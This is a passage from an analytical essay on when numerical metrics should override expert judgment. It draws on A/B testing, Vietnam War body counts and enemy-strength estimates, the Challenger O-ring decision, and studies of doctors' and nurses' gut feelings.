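A made-up example shows how an expert can have real knowledge and still do damage. Suppose a formula gives the right yes-or-no answer in 800 of 1,000 cases. The expert reverses it in 100 of them:

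- Ten are true broken legs, and the formula would have been wrong in nine. Reversing these gains nine correct answers and loses one.
- The other 90 merely feel unusual, and the formula would have been right in 72, its normal rate. Reversing these gains 18 correct answers and loses 72.

The total falls from 800 to 754. A manager who sees only the totals will ban reversals, which restores the 800 but gives up the eight extra correct answers from the broken legs. A better rule would let the expert overrule the formula only by citing a fact that someone else can check. But it would also stop an expert who is uneasy and can't say why, and such unease is sometimes right.

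Another solution is to make the expert's observations part of the formula. In one early study in which a formula beat expert judgment, the formula used impressionistic ratings by psychiatric raters. In a 1972 study by Hillel Einhorn, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer of the lymphatic system. They rated several features of each biopsy and then the overall severity of the disease. Their overall ratings had almost no relation to how long the patients lived, but a formula that combined their ratings of the separate features did predict survival.

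This suggests a fairer way to treat soft information than the Argentine bank's habit of discounting grades from distant loan officers. A formula fitted to past loans would weight an officer's grades by how well they had predicted defaults, however far away the officer worked. But fitting the formula requires many past cases with known outcomes, and nobody has collected these for most kinds of expert worry.

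### Which product launches resemble the studied cases

The case for numbers is strongest when a company has made many similar decisions, soon learns how each turned out, and agrees on what counts as success. Choosing a shade of blue or adjusting the order of search results fits these conditions well. A designer who overrules a large, well-run test on such a question is probably wrong, unless the objection is about how the whole page fits together.

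Having to decide before the long-term results are known is less of a problem than critics often assume. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) summarizes a workshop of 26 specialists from 15 online platforms and four universities. Companies mostly care about results over months or years, but they usually have to decide after a few days or weeks. The participants agreed that changes that help in the short run seldom do harm in the long run. A review of 200 tests at Netflix found that in 95 percent of them, the decision after two weeks would have matched the one after two months. Two months is still not very long, and Sigerson and colleagues acknowledge that systematic public evidence is scarce, partly because companies tend to stop tests whose early results look bad.

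The exceptions are mostly about quality, pricing and getting more money from users. YouTube once lowered the ranking of videos it classified as trashy or tabloid-style. After three weeks, people were watching 0.5 percent less, but after three months they were watching more than a comparison group. Facebook switched off some of its quality measures for a random group of users. After a month they were more active by most metrics, but after two years they were less active. Someone who argued against clickbait from experience would have been right, but would have lost the argument if it had been decided on the one-month figures.

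Short tests can also be a poor guide to new products and radical changes, which may have little in common with past experiments. Sigerson and colleagues think it is appropriate for decision-makers to adjust an estimate when they know how the current case differs from earlier ones. This is the same kind of exception as Meehl's broken leg, and it carries the same risk that people who want to launch will find a difference whenever the estimate disappoints them.

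Rare, serious harms are least like the cases that have been studied. Suppose a new version badly hurts one user in 100,000, and a company tests it on 50,000 people. There is about a 61 percent chance that no one in the test is hurt. If the company then launches to 100 million people, the new version will badly hurt about 1,000 of them. Even if the test were flawless and its counts of clicks and return visits were accurate to a tenth of a percent, those figures would be almost no evidence about the harm. If a tester has noticed signs of the harm, neither Meehl's studies nor Microsoft's experiments give the company a reason to prefer the metrics to the tester's observation.

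## What the body counts did in Vietnam

Unlike a company testing changes to a website, the people running the Vietnam War had only one case to learn from, and they disagreed about what winning would look like. The war also made the McNamara fallacy famous, but much of the usual short account is wrong. In that account, McNamara counted dead enemy soldiers, the count kept rising, and he went on believing that America was winning. In fact, he doubted the war earlier than this account suggests, and some of the best warnings he received were numerical.

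### Attrition and the crossover point

*No Sure Victory* (Daddis, 2009) contrasts Vietnam with Normandy in 1944, where commanders could follow their progress on a map. Vietnam had no front line, and holding ground no longer showed who was ahead. The United States turned to attrition, wearing the enemy down by killing or capturing its soldiers. At a conference in Honolulu in February 1966, McNamara and Secretary of State Dean Rusk gave General William Westmoreland, the American commander in Vietnam, several goals for the year. These included destroying enemy forces as fast as the enemy could field new men, raising the share of the population living in secure areas, and denying the enemy more of its bases. Westmoreland thought attrition had to come first.

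The "crossover point" was officials' term for the moment when enemy losses overtook replacements. If the enemy loses 3,000 men a week and can replace only 2,500, its forces shrink by 500 a week, and its leaders may eventually give up. If it can replace 3,500, the same losses don't shrink its forces. A body count therefore can't show progress toward the crossover point without an estimate of replacements, which is much harder to make. The strategy also assumed that the enemy couldn't choose to lose fewer men.

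After a fight, American units counted the bodies they could find and reported the number to Westmoreland's headquarters, the Military Assistance Command, Vietnam (MACV). Moïse explains in *The War in Numbers* that MACV then added an allowance for wounded men who would die later or be permanently disabled. The allowance was 28 for every 100 known dead at first and 35 by 1967, when MACV would count 1,000 bodies as 1,350 losses.

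Around the start of 1967, Robert Komer of the White House staff wrote in a memo that he suspected the enemy had already passed the crossover point. The memo appears in *U.S. Ground Strategy and Force Deployments*, part of the Pentagon Papers, the Defense Department's secret history of the war. Komer was optimistic, but he listed things that could upset his forecast. North Vietnam might send more men south. He thought the hardest thing to predict was whether the United States would seem ready for a long war, which he called crucial. According to *In Retrospect*, McNamara's memoir of the war, written with VanDeMark, Westmoreland concluded in the spring of 1967 that his forces had reached the crossover point.

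### More than 180 measures

Daddis calls it an "inaccurate simplification" to say, as most histories do, that the Army judged the war by body counts alone. *A Vicious Entanglement, Part V* (Askonas, 2017), which draws on Daddis's work, says that MACV collected more than 180 measures, including enemy activity, the training of South Vietnamese troops and popular opinion. Computers in Saigon processed them day and night, but MACV lacked a strategy definite enough to rank them. If roads became safer in a month when more village officials fled, nobody could say whether the war had gone better or worse.

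In *Are We Winning?*, a short history of how the American military has measured progress, Mushen and Schroden (2014) still call the body count the primary measure from 1966 to 1968. Both descriptions could be accurate, since an organization can collect 180 figures and base promotions on one of them.

Many of the other figures measured effort instead of results. Moïse gives an example from 1964, when American advisers began judging South Vietnam's coastal patrols by how many fishing boats they searched for weapons each month. The patrols moved away from the waters where they were more likely to find the enemy and into crowded fishing grounds, where they could search many boats quickly.

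The most ambitious measure was the Hamlet Evaluation System, which began in 1967 and covered nearly 12,000 hamlets, the small settlements that make up a village. Each month it graded them on security and on services such as schools and health care. Grades ranged from A, where the government had all but eliminated the communist guerrillas known as the Viet Cong, to E, where the guerrillas dominated at night. A sixth category covered hamlets the guerrillas controlled outright. According to Mushen and Schroden, headquarters combined the results into one overall number for pacification, the effort to bring the countryside under government control.

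Local knowledge was lost as the counts moved up the hierarchy. *Embracing the Fog of War* (Connable, 2012) argues that centralized totals were misleading in Vietnam and again in Afghanistan. A reviewer of the book adds that more roadside bombs may be a sign of a desperate enemy in one hamlet and a newly arrived one in the next. A total would then be misleading even if soldiers had counted every bomb.

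Moïse thinks the hamlet ratings were probably more realistic than either the body count or MACV's estimates of enemy strength, even though officers could influence the grades for their own areas and often pushed them up. By his figures, the share of rated hamlets in the three best categories rose from 40 percent in January 1967 to 45 percent a year later, but was back to 40 percent in May 1968, after the Tet Offensive, a wave of communist attacks on towns and cities across South Vietnam. By early 1970 it had reached 81 percent, although fewer than 4 percent of hamlets had an A. The totals left out most of what a district adviser knew, but they seem to have followed the general direction of the war.

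### Inflated counts and plausible totals

The best-known evidence that officers exaggerated the body count comes from Douglas Kinnard, a retired general who had become a political scientist. According to Frank Jones of the US Army War College, Kinnard sent a 60-question survey in 1974 to 173 Army generals who had commanded in Vietnam, and 64 percent replied. Of those who replied, 61 percent, or about 68 generals, said the counts were "often inflated", and 55 percent thought the kill ratio, the number of enemy dead for each death on the American side, was a misleading guide to progress.

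Kinnard promised the generals anonymity, which probably made their answers franker. But they were looking back on a war that had gone badly, and their answers don't show how much the body counts were exaggerated. Moïse quotes Norman Schwarzkopf, who commanded a battalion in Vietnam and later led American forces in the 1991 Gulf War, as recalling that superiors would radio after a battle to ask for the body count. When he said he didn't know, they told him to make one up.

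Officers had strong reasons to comply. Askonas notes that a field command usually lasted six or twelve months, too short to win villagers over to the government. The body count was the only measure a commander could reliably raise before the next performance review. Commanders neglected pacification and went looking for fights, as the theory of the teacher who is paid for test scores predicts. Some also invented deaths or counted them twice, which is a case of Goodhart's law.

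The worst example is Operation Speedy Express. The 9th Infantry Division, under Major General Julian Ewell, reported 10,899 enemy dead and 2,579 captured but found only 748 weapons, about one for every 15 dead. Surviving guerrillas may have carried off some of the missing rifles, but a gap this wide suggests that many of the dead were civilians. The officials in charge of pacification were furious because the operation had undone years of their work, but the Army promoted Ewell.

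Historians who have examined the national total mostly think it was roughly right. Askonas judges, from what is now known of North Vietnamese losses, that American estimates were off by no more than 15 or 20 percent. Moïse thinks the total was about right or even too low, since more than half of the communist soldiers' deaths happened where nobody could count them.

The two historians give conflicting reasons for the total's accuracy. Askonas says that the largest share of the count came from artillery and bombing, and that these deaths were assessed more carefully than those reported by infantry patrols. Moïse says that troops could seldom inspect the places they had shelled or bombed, and that invented bodies happened to offset uncounted ones.

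Officials in Washington knew the counts were exaggerated but thought the trend could still be informative. The Pentagon Papers note that enemy losses had always been overstated but that the bias was "reasonably consistent". This reasoning is sound if the bias is constant. But suppose 1,000 enemy soldiers die every week all year, while growing pressure from above pushes the exaggeration from 20 percent to 50. The reported weekly count rises from 1,200 to 1,500, and headquarters sees a 25 percent improvement even though actual enemy deaths have not changed.

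An accurate national total is also weak evidence about any one division. The count gave Westmoreland a fair estimate of enemy deaths, but it also made Ewell look like one of the army's most successful commanders. Better counting would not have saved the strategy either. Askonas thinks the serious errors were misjudging how many deaths the enemy would accept and how far it could control its own losses.

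### Fifty-six firefights

Civilian analysts in the Pentagon had identified the second of those errors by the spring of 1967. They worked in the Systems Analysis office under Alain Enthoven, who reported to McNamara. MACV had just asked for more troops than the roughly 480,000 already approved, either about 84,000 more, which it called the minimum essential force, or about 202,000 more. Enthoven's staff asked how the extra troops would affect enemy losses.

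They began by assuming, in MACV's favor, that the enemy could not control its losses and would lose more men as American forces grew. The Pentagon Papers reproduce the result.

| American force | Weekly enemy losses at the rate of early 1967 | Weekly enemy losses at the average rate of 1966 |
|---|---|---|
| Already approved | 3,188 | 2,121 |
| With the smaller request | 3,404 | 2,265 |
| With the larger request | 3,696 | 2,460 |

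MACV and the intelligence agencies agreed that the enemy could replace 3,265 men a week indefinitely. At the 1966 rate, neither troop request would bring enemy losses near that level. At the unusually high rate of early 1967, the larger request would bring losses to 431 men a week above it, and the analysts calculated that destroying the enemy would then take more than ten years.

The analysts then tested the assumption itself in a study from May 1967, reprinted in Thayer (1975), *A Systems Analysis View of the Vietnam War 1965-1972*. They took detailed accounts of 56 firefights from 1966, each involving at least a platoon, and sorted them by how the fight had begun.

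| How the fight began | Number of fights |
|---|---|
| The enemy attacked American troops as they arrived on the battlefield | 7 |
| The enemy attacked an American defensive position | 17 |
| The enemy ambushed or surrounded a moving American unit | 13 |
| An American unit came upon a dug-in enemy and was largely surprised | 7 |
| An American unit attacked a dug-in enemy whose position it knew | 3 |
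| An American unit ambushed a moving enemy unit | 5 |
| The two sides met by chance | 4 |

In the first five groups, which make up 47 of the 56 fights, the enemy had knowingly chosen to fight. In 44 of those, it also had the advantage of surprise. The enemy usually lost these battles badly, but it could limit its losses by fighting less often. The analysts estimated that it could probably hold them to about 2,000 a week however many troops the United States sent. If so, the crossover point was out of reach, because American commanders could not control how often the enemy fought.

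Two other sources supported the same conclusion. An Army study of a different set of battles found that the enemy had started 88 percent of them. The analysts also read commanders' reports on 77 operations, but most were too vague to help much. The analysts could tell which side had sought the fight for only about a third of the enemy casualties, and in that third it was the enemy 62 percent of the time. Enthoven added that American forces had grown by 23 percent during 1966 while enemy losses had grown by only 13 percent.

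MACV should not have been surprised by this. It had already admitted to McNamara that the enemy could refuse to fight, and one of its generals had said as early as October 1965 that successful American operations would make the enemy stand and fight less often. Yet Enthoven complained in a May 4 memo to McNamara that the enemy's ability to avoid battle had "played no role" in MACV's analysis of how many troops it needed. The generals knew about this ability but left it out of their plans, which is close to Yankelovich's second step.

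The analysts followed up in September 1968 with monthly figures from January 1966 through June 1968. Thayer's collection shows that the number of enemy attacks accounted for 84 percent of the month-to-month variation in enemy combat deaths and 87 percent of the variation in American combat deaths. The number of large allied operations had almost no connection with enemy deaths, while the number of days that allied battalions spent on operations accounted for 39 percent of the variation in them.

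The Army staff objected that the comparison was unfair because it counted every enemy attack separately but counted an allied operation with a dozen clashes only once. The staff also argued that an army that mainly avoids combat isn't dominating the battlefield. The analysts replied that this idea of initiative suited the Korean War better than a guerrilla war, which one side can win by outlasting the other.

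The Army was right about the counting. The 30 months also included the Tet Offensive, and a few extremely violent months can account for much of a correlation. The firefight study is better evidence because it looked at how each battle began. But its 56 cases were probably not a random sample, since two writers had compiled the accounts and such accounts tend to favor dramatic fights.

Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) analysts were also skeptical of the crossover point. On May 23, 1967, they reported that the communists were still expanding their main forces and could probably maintain their overall strength for another year. McNamara concedes in his memoir that the CIA was right and Westmoreland was wrong.

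In the spring of 1967, the generals were relying mainly on their judgment. Enthoven's staff found "no known calculations" behind MACV's request, only broad goals such as driving the enemy into the hinterlands. The skeptics had the better numbers. This episode complicates the view that Vietnam shows numbers defeating judgment, and it supports the view that numbers should often prevail.

But Enthoven also made arguments that numbers couldn't prove, and they were at least as important as the arithmetic. A draft memo he took to McNamara on May 1 began with nationalism, which he thought had carried the North Vietnamese through war with the Japanese and the French. He described a race between building a stable South Vietnam and losing the American public's support, and warned that more troops would speed up the loss. He wrote that Hanoi's best strategy was to keep its losses low enough to bear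 but high enough to tempt the Americans into sending more men.

The warning also reached McNamara, who was already thinking along the same lines and had asked an aide, John McNaughton, to draft a memo to President Lyndon Johnson. According to the Pentagon Papers, Enthoven's "hard" data was the kind of support McNamara understood, and it backed up most of what he already believed. Systems Analysis also sent about 350 copies of its regular report, which had carried the firefight study, to the White House staff, the State Department, the CIA and the military commands. So loss of information within the hierarchy can't explain why the war continued to grow.

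### The dispute over enemy strength

The other half of the attrition calculation was the estimate of enemy strength, which was far less reliable than the body count. Moïse shows how little work went into parts of it. MACV listed 39,175 people in the communists' political organization in January 1966 and exactly the same number in September 1967. The figure for irregulars, meaning guerrillas and part-time militia, stayed at 112,760 for more than a year. Moïse says these numbers hardly deserved to be called guesses, although their precision made them look carefully counted.

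MACV's intelligence officers knew these figures were too low. By May 1967 they had prepared new ones, which roughly doubled the political category and raised the guerrillas and militia by more than half. Westmoreland, worried about how the press, Congress and the president would react, blocked the change. At meetings that summer, the CIA pressed for higher numbers. Even the lowest figures MACV's analysts could defend were adding up to well over 400,000, but the command had already given reporters a total of 297,000. Its intelligence chief, Brigadier General Phillip Davidson, told his officers that headquarters would not accept anything higher than the number the press already had.

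MACV solved the problem by changing what it counted. In October it raised its figures for guerrillas and support troops but dropped the militia and the political organization from the total. Reported enemy strength fell from 295,840 to 235,852 in a month.

Pressure for low numbers soon also affected the count of regular North Vietnamese soldiers. MACV put their number at 55,744 on January 31, 1968, as the Tet Offensive was beginning. By July, it had quietly accepted that the January figure should have been 93,501. Moïse thinks honest figures might have led officials to take warnings of the offensive more seriously. Instead, Westmoreland's assessment at the end of 1967 described an enemy in noticeable decline and struggling to find recruits, according to another volume of the Pentagon Papers.

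The officers who held down the estimate of enemy strength were thinking about reporters and members of Congress. Of all the evidence from Vietnam, this best fits Porter's view that officials use numbers to protect themselves from distrustful outsiders. It also shows how publishing a number can make it harder for officials to change their position. A general who had told reporters only that the enemy was weakening could have changed his mind gradually, but one who had said the enemy numbered 297,000 would have had to explain an increase of 100,000.

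However, Porter's theory is about officials who prefer calculation to their own judgment, and here the officials overruled the analysts who did the calculating. One of the analysts later published an account titled "Being Ordered to Lie". It is less certain whether anyone deceived Washington. CBS alleged in a 1982 documentary that Westmoreland had ordered the low estimates to support his claims of progress, and Westmoreland sued the network for libel. McNamara says in his memoir that CBS was wrong to portray Westmoreland as having lied to him and the president.

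### What McNamara ignored and what he knew

Much of McNamara's reputation for dismissing anything without a number comes from two stories. In the first, Edward Lansdale, an Air Force general with long experience of guerrilla war in Asia, looked at McNamara's list of things to measure in Vietnam and told him it left out the feelings of the people there. McNamara penciled in an "X factor", asked how to measure it, and began to erase it when Lansdale had no answer. In the second, Desmond FitzGerald, a senior CIA official who briefed McNamara regularly, told him the statistics seemed wrong and the war would be harder than they indicated. When McNamara asked why, FitzGerald could offer only instinct. McNamara looked at him in disbelief and never asked for another briefing.

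Lansdale told the first story himself, years later. The second is best known from David Halberstam's *The Best and the Brightest* (1972), which doesn't name a source. Both stories favor McNamara's critics, and neither seems to rest on a record made at the time. If the FitzGerald story is true, McNamara clearly dismissed a warning because it came without a measurement. It would be a clearer case of bias if he had known how often FitzGerald's instincts were right.

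In a better-documented episode from October 1963, the State Department's intelligence bureau used the kind of statistics McNamara trusted to show that the war was going badly. Moïse reports that McNamara was furious and asked Rusk to make sure nothing like it happened again. This time he was rejecting numbers, which suggests that he disliked bad news. By December he was admitting that the war was going badly.

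From then on, McNamara was more often aware of the war's problems. Daddis quotes a White House meeting on December 18, 1965, at which Johnson asked whether there was "no sure victory" whatever the military did. McNamara agreed and added, "We have been too optimistic." In a memo the next month, he told Johnson that the communists believed time was on their side and warned that a larger American force probably wouldn't tightly limit their operations. But in the same memo, he recommended doubling the force, from 179,000 to 368,000.

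In *Actions Recommended for Vietnam*, an October memo to the president, McNamara (1966) wrote that he saw "no reasonable way to bring the war to an end soon." He wrote that the enemy's morale had not broken and that its strategy was to keep the Americans busy and wait them out. He accepted that the enemy was losing more than 60,000 men a year, but wrote that it could more than replace them. In another passage, printed in *Key Texts From Pentagon's Vietnam Study*, he wrote that the South Vietnamese government controlled little more of the population than before and that the communists' political organization was thriving in most of the country.

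Someone who had reached Yankelovich's third or fourth step could not have written this memo, whatever the Lansdale story shows about the early 1960s. McNamara had the body count and believed it was roughly right, but he gave more weight to morale, politics and patience, none of which had a reliable measure.

McNamara also acted on some of his doubts, recommending in the same memo that American forces level off at 470,000. The Pentagon Papers report that in 1967 he led an attempt within the administration to scale back the bombing of North Vietnam. He and Enthoven's staff helped to hold off MACV's request for roughly 670,000 troops, and the Pentagon Papers call the resulting compromise "slightly more of the same". By Moïse's figures, the United States had 485,600 troops in Vietnam at the end of 1967 and 536,100 a year later, after McNamara had left office. Troop levels stayed well below MACV's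 request but still rose, in support of a strategy that McNamara no longer expected to work.

In his memoir, McNamara defends counting much as he had in his 1967 speech. He grants that nobody can quantify honor or beauty, but insists that "things you can count, you ought to count", and that these include deaths in a war of attrition. This is hard to dispute, since anyone who wanted to know whether attrition was working had to estimate enemy losses. Enthoven's staff used such estimates to show that it wasn't. But McNamara doesn't answer the complaint about how the count affected the officers who had to supply it. He says only that the reports were often misleading.

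Enthoven and Wayne Smith, a colleague at Systems Analysis, thought the government had analyzed the war too little. *Too Little McNamara?*, Barrett's review of their book in Time, reports their complaint that nobody had insisted on a systematic effort to understand the war. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, dismissed the studies Enthoven offered, and some findings came only after the government had committed itself. Enthoven and Smith were defending their own office, but the dates support their complaint. The firefight study appeared in May 1967, about two years after American combat troops arrived, and it used accounts of battles from 1966, so analysts could have done much of it sooner.

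In his memoir, McNamara also says that since his years at Harvard he had followed the rule that anyone with an objective and a plan must check whether the plan is working, and change the plan or the objective if it isn't. By October 1966 he had checked and found that the plan was failing. Changing the objective was up to Johnson, who would have had to tell the country that the war was not worth winning or could not be won. None of the four explanations covers the failure to change the objective, because they concern the weight people give to evidence, and McNamara was by then giving the bad news roughly the weight it deserved. His misgivings stayed in secret documents that the public first read when the Pentagon Papers leaked in 1971.

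## How much an expert's unexplained worry is worth

The four explanations disagree most about an expert who thinks something is wrong but can't prove it. Someone who shares Meehl's doubts about experts would ask how often this expert had been right before and, without an answer, would rely on the metrics. The other three explanations each give a reason why an organization might dismiss the worry even when it deserves attention. The most famous case is that of the engineers who tried to stop the last launch of the space shuttle Challenger, but a single case can't show how often such worries are right. Medical researchers have come closer to measuring this by recording people's worries and then waiting to see what happened.

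### The Challenger teleconference

On the evening of January 27, 1986, 34 people in Utah, Alabama and Florida held a conference call about whether Challenger should fly the next morning. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets, were worried about the cold. Rubber O-rings were meant to keep hot gas from escaping through the joints between each booster's segments. The forecast for launch time was about 26°F (−3°C). On the coldest earlier launch, in January 1985, the O-rings had been at 53°F (12°C).

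The engineers later told the Rogers Commission, the presidential commission on the accident, about the call. Roger Boisjoly of Thiokol had argued that a cold O-ring is harder and so takes longer to move into the gap it has to seal. He compared this to shoving a brick rather than a sponge into a crack. He had inspected the boosters from the January 1985 launch and found jet-black grease between the O-rings, a sign that hot gas had got past the first ring. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, recommended not launching below 53°F.

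Someone on the call asked Boisjoly to quantify his concern. He said he couldn't, but that he knew the cold was "away from goodness". Someone else pointed out that gas had also got past a ring on a launch at 75°F. Boisjoly replied that the leak on the cold launch had been much worse, but again had to admit he had no more data. In his account on the Online Ethics Center's website, he writes that NASA asked him for numbers several times.

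George Hardy, a senior engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, said he was appalled by the recommendation, though he wouldn't launch against the contractor's advice. Thiokol's managers asked for five minutes off the line and took about thirty. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, went over the evidence again with photographs and a sketch, and gave up when nobody seemed to be listening. A senior vice president, Jerry Mason, then told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Thiokol came back on the line and recommended launching. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds into its flight, killing all seven people on board.

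Lund testified that Thiokol had always had to show NASA that it was ready to fly. That night, he said, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready", and he didn't notice the change until days later. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, pointed out that this was impossible to prove. Even on the flight that killed the crew, five of the six joints between booster segments held. At most, someone could have offered a probability of failure, but nobody on the call had an estimate.

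Boisjoly based his worry on a mechanism, photographs and months of work on the problem, and lacked only a number. The managers who favored launching had one, from tests Mason recalled in which an O-ring still sealed after engineers had cut an eighth of an inch out of it. That figure was about how much of a ring could be missing, but Boisjoly mainly feared that a stiff ring would move too slowly.

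The worry also never reached the top officials, because Stanley Reinartz, the shuttle project manager at Marshall, decided not to pass it on to the two levels above him. The commission thought it highly unlikely that those officials would have launched if they had known all the facts.

### Why a hunch could not stop a launch

The sociologist Diane Vaughan (1997), who studied NASA's original records, argues in *Targets for Firefighting Safety* that managers followed the safety rules, and that the rules were part of the trouble. She rejects the popular story that reckless managers broke the rules to stay on schedule. NASA had inherited high technical standards from the Apollo moon program. Hunches had a place in the laboratory, but in launch decisions "the subjective and intuitive were not allowed". An engineer needed a flawless analysis based on quantitative data.

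Vaughan (1998), in *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations*, uses Porter's phrase "trust in numbers" for this attitude and finds it throughout the engineering profession. The case fits Porter's theory only loosely, because the engineers and managers who asked Boisjoly for numbers had worked with Thiokol for years and were hardly distrustful outsiders. They seem to have asked because asking for numbers was standard practice in their profession.

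Thiokol's engineers also weakened their own case. They wanted a decision before midnight, when expensive launch preparations would begin, so they divided up the charts and faxed them without checking them together. NASA's managers found errors that contradicted the argument. All but two of the engineers later agreed that the analysis was flawed and unlikely to convince anyone.

Vaughan proposes requiring different evidence for different decisions. It is sensible to require a rigorous quantitative analysis before launching, but in conditions nobody has met before, the intuition of the people closest to the hardware should be enough to stop a launch. This is persuasive when little is lost by waiting. Challenger could have waited until that afternoon, when the temperature was forecast to be between 40 and 50°F, though even that was colder than any earlier launch.

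Some of Vaughan's other findings make the engineers look less farsighted. The engineers who objected that night had repeatedly recommended flying in earlier years, despite damage to the O-rings. Vaughan found that some engineers favored launching, although Boisjoly testified that none spoke in favor of it. She also found that the commission called only opponents of the launch to testify. Nearly all the contractor's engineers left the call expecting more damage to the boosters, not a catastrophe. One person did fear a catastrophe but said nothing, because NASA's norms about who could speak seemed to exclude people in that role.

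### What the flight record showed

NASA could have gotten the missing number from its earlier flights. The Presidential Commission printed two graphs of O-ring damage against temperature. The first contains only the seven flights with damage, which took place at 53 to 75°F and show no obvious pattern. The second adds the flights without damage, all of which took place at 66°F or above.

| Temperature of the joints at launch | Flights with O-ring damage | Flights without |
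|---|---|---|
| 53 to 63°F | 4 | 0 |
| 66 to 81°F | 3 | 16 |

If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones would be about 0.4 percent (35 in 8,855). Choosing the cutoff after looking at the data makes the pattern seem a little stronger than it is, but the pattern would still have been a serious warning.

In 1989 three statisticians, Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley, published a fuller analysis of the same 23 flights. They fitted a curve for the chance of O-ring damage at each temperature, then estimated the chance of catastrophic failure. Their estimate was at least 13 percent at 31°F, the temperature at which Challenger flew, and about 2 percent at 60°F. The University of Waterloo has used their article to teach statistics students what can go wrong when people judge a trend from only part of the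 data.

If those figures are right, waiting for a 60-degree day would have cut the risk by 11 percentage points. That was worth doing if losing the shuttle and its crew was more than about nine times as bad as the delay, and it clearly was. The estimate for 31°F is shaky because it extends the curve 22 degrees below the coldest flight on record, but a rough figure would have been much more useful to the people on the call than none.

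Writers disagree about whether the engineers could have graphed damage against temperature that night. Edward Tufte, an expert on displaying data, thought a simple graph would have saved the astronauts. Vaughan also thinks they had the data, since two investigators for the commission, neither of them an engineer, later charted it. *Tufte and the Morton Thiokol Engineers on the Challenger* (2002) replies that the engineers didn't know the temperatures of all the launches, though they had tried to find out, and that Tufte misunderstood which effect they were worried about. The two sides are partly talking about different things, since the temperatures were on record somewhere but apparently not available to the engineers meeting in Utah.

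It would have been better to investigate the worry the year before. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), on the loss of a second shuttle, recounts that engineers realized after the cold launch of January 1985 that they needed data on temperature and O-ring damage. The work stayed "on the back burner", partly because such cold seemed unlikely to return to Florida. Boisjoly testified that he and Thompson had been trying since October to get data on how well cold O-rings spring back. So NASA's managers were asking for a number that nobody had given the engineers the means to produce.

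### Doctors' gut feelings about sick children

The engineers' warning about Challenger is famous because they were right, and few people remember the worries about launches that went well. To find out how much a worry is worth, researchers have to record it before anyone knows the outcome and count the false alarms too.

Van den Bruel, Thompson and colleagues published such a study, *Clinicians’ gut feeling about serious infections in children*, in the BMJ in 2012. It covered 3,890 children in Flanders, Belgium, who saw a general practitioner or community pediatrician soon after falling ill. At the end of each visit, before any test results, the doctor recorded whether the history and examination pointed to a serious illness and, separately, any gut feeling that something was wrong, even without knowing why. A panel that hadn't seen these answers later identified the 21 children who had gone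 to the hospital with a serious infection such as pneumonia or meningitis.

Of the 3,369 children who did not seem seriously ill when the doctor examined them, six had a serious infection.

| Doctor's gut feeling | Serious infection | No serious infection |
|---|---|---|
| Something is wrong | 2 | 44 |
| Nothing wrong | 4 | 3,319 |

The doctors had a bad feeling about 33 percent of the children with a serious infection and 1.3 percent of the others. Dividing the first figure by the second gives a likelihood ratio of 25.5, meaning the feeling was that many times as common among the children with a serious infection. A signal with a ratio of 1 is worthless, and few symptoms or signs have a ratio as high as 25.

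Acting on every gut feeling would have caught two of the six missed cases but raised 44 false alarms. That is worthwhile if acting means a careful second look and a follow-up visit, but not obviously worthwhile if it means sending all 46 children to an emergency department. Van den Bruel and colleagues recommend a full examination, advice from a more experienced doctor and clear instructions to the parents about what to watch for.

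The ratio depends on only two children. Its 95 percent confidence interval runs from 7.9 to 82, and if the doctor who saw one of them had not had a gut feeling, the ratio would have been about 13. Among all 3,890 children, doctors had a gut feeling about 13 of the 21 who were seriously ill, and the ratio was 22.4. This is firmer evidence that the feeling is linked to serious illness. But some of those children plainly looked ill, so it is weaker evidence that the feeling adds to an examination.

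The gut feelings had identifiable causes. Among children who hadn't seemed seriously ill, the odds of a doctor having a gut feeling were about 36 times higher when the parents thought the illness was unlike any the child had had before. Drowsiness and not laughing also mattered, but fever made no difference. The doctors' gut feelings were therefore based partly on soft information from the parents, who knew how the child normally behaved.

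Doctors didn't always act on the feeling. In nine of the 21 serious cases, the doctor did not refer the child at the first visit, despite having recorded a gut feeling that something was wrong in four of them. One of the four was a five-year-old with a normal temperature who was drowsy and wouldn't laugh. The doctor's working diagnosis was a viral stomach infection and a respiratory infection.

Later studies have been less encouraging. *What gives rise to clinician gut feeling* followed 8,394 children in England with coughs and respiratory infections. After the researchers adjusted for symptoms and other factors, a doctor's gut feeling no longer predicted which children would come back sicker. The feeling may add little to a list of symptoms, or treatment may have worked, since doctors with a gut feeling prescribed more antibiotics and referred more children to hospitals. In *Value of parental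 concern and clinician's gut feeling*, a gut feeling that a feverish child had a serious infection was "of limited prognostic value", especially from doctors still in training. The doctors' sense that a child was fine was more useful.

One solution is to put the feeling into a formula, as Einhorn did with doctors' ratings of biopsies. Van den Bruel and Thompson describe a rule with four warning signs: shortness of breath, a temperature above 39.5°C, diarrhea in a child aged one to two and a half, and the doctor's gut feeling. The rule flags 97 percent of children with a serious infection and clears 87 percent of those without one. A doctor using the rule doesn't have to defend the feeling, because it counts as a sign like the others.

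### Nurses who think a patient is getting worse

Nurses spend more time with hospital patients than doctors do, and may notice a decline before the monitors show it. *Nurses' worry or concern and early recognition of deteriorating patients*, a review of the research, found that nurses often describe having worried before a patient's vital signs changed. But the studies it covers were retrospective, and a nurse who knows that a patient collapsed may easily remember having been uneasy.

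In *The fifth vital sign?*, Romero-Brufau, Gaines and colleagues (2019) avoided this problem by collecting the worries first. Nurses in four units at the Mayo Clinic in Minnesota scored their worry about each patient from 0 to 4 at the start of every shift and updated the score when it changed. A score of 2 or more meant the nurse thought the patient was getting worse. The nurses scored 3,185 patients over 31,159 shifts.

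| Nurse's worry score | Chance of a move to intensive care within a day | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Any score | 0.15% | — |
| 3 or 4 | 2.6% | 17.8 |
| 4 | 5.8% | 40.4 |

Even after the highest score, about 94 percent of patients did not go to intensive care within a day. Those alarms weren't necessarily false, because the staff may have treated the problem on the ward. Three reviewers who couldn't see the scores examined 492 occasions on which a nurse had flagged a patient. In 77 percent of them, at least two of the three agreed that the patient was deteriorating. The figure was 68 percent for nurses with less than a year of experience and 79 percent for the rest.

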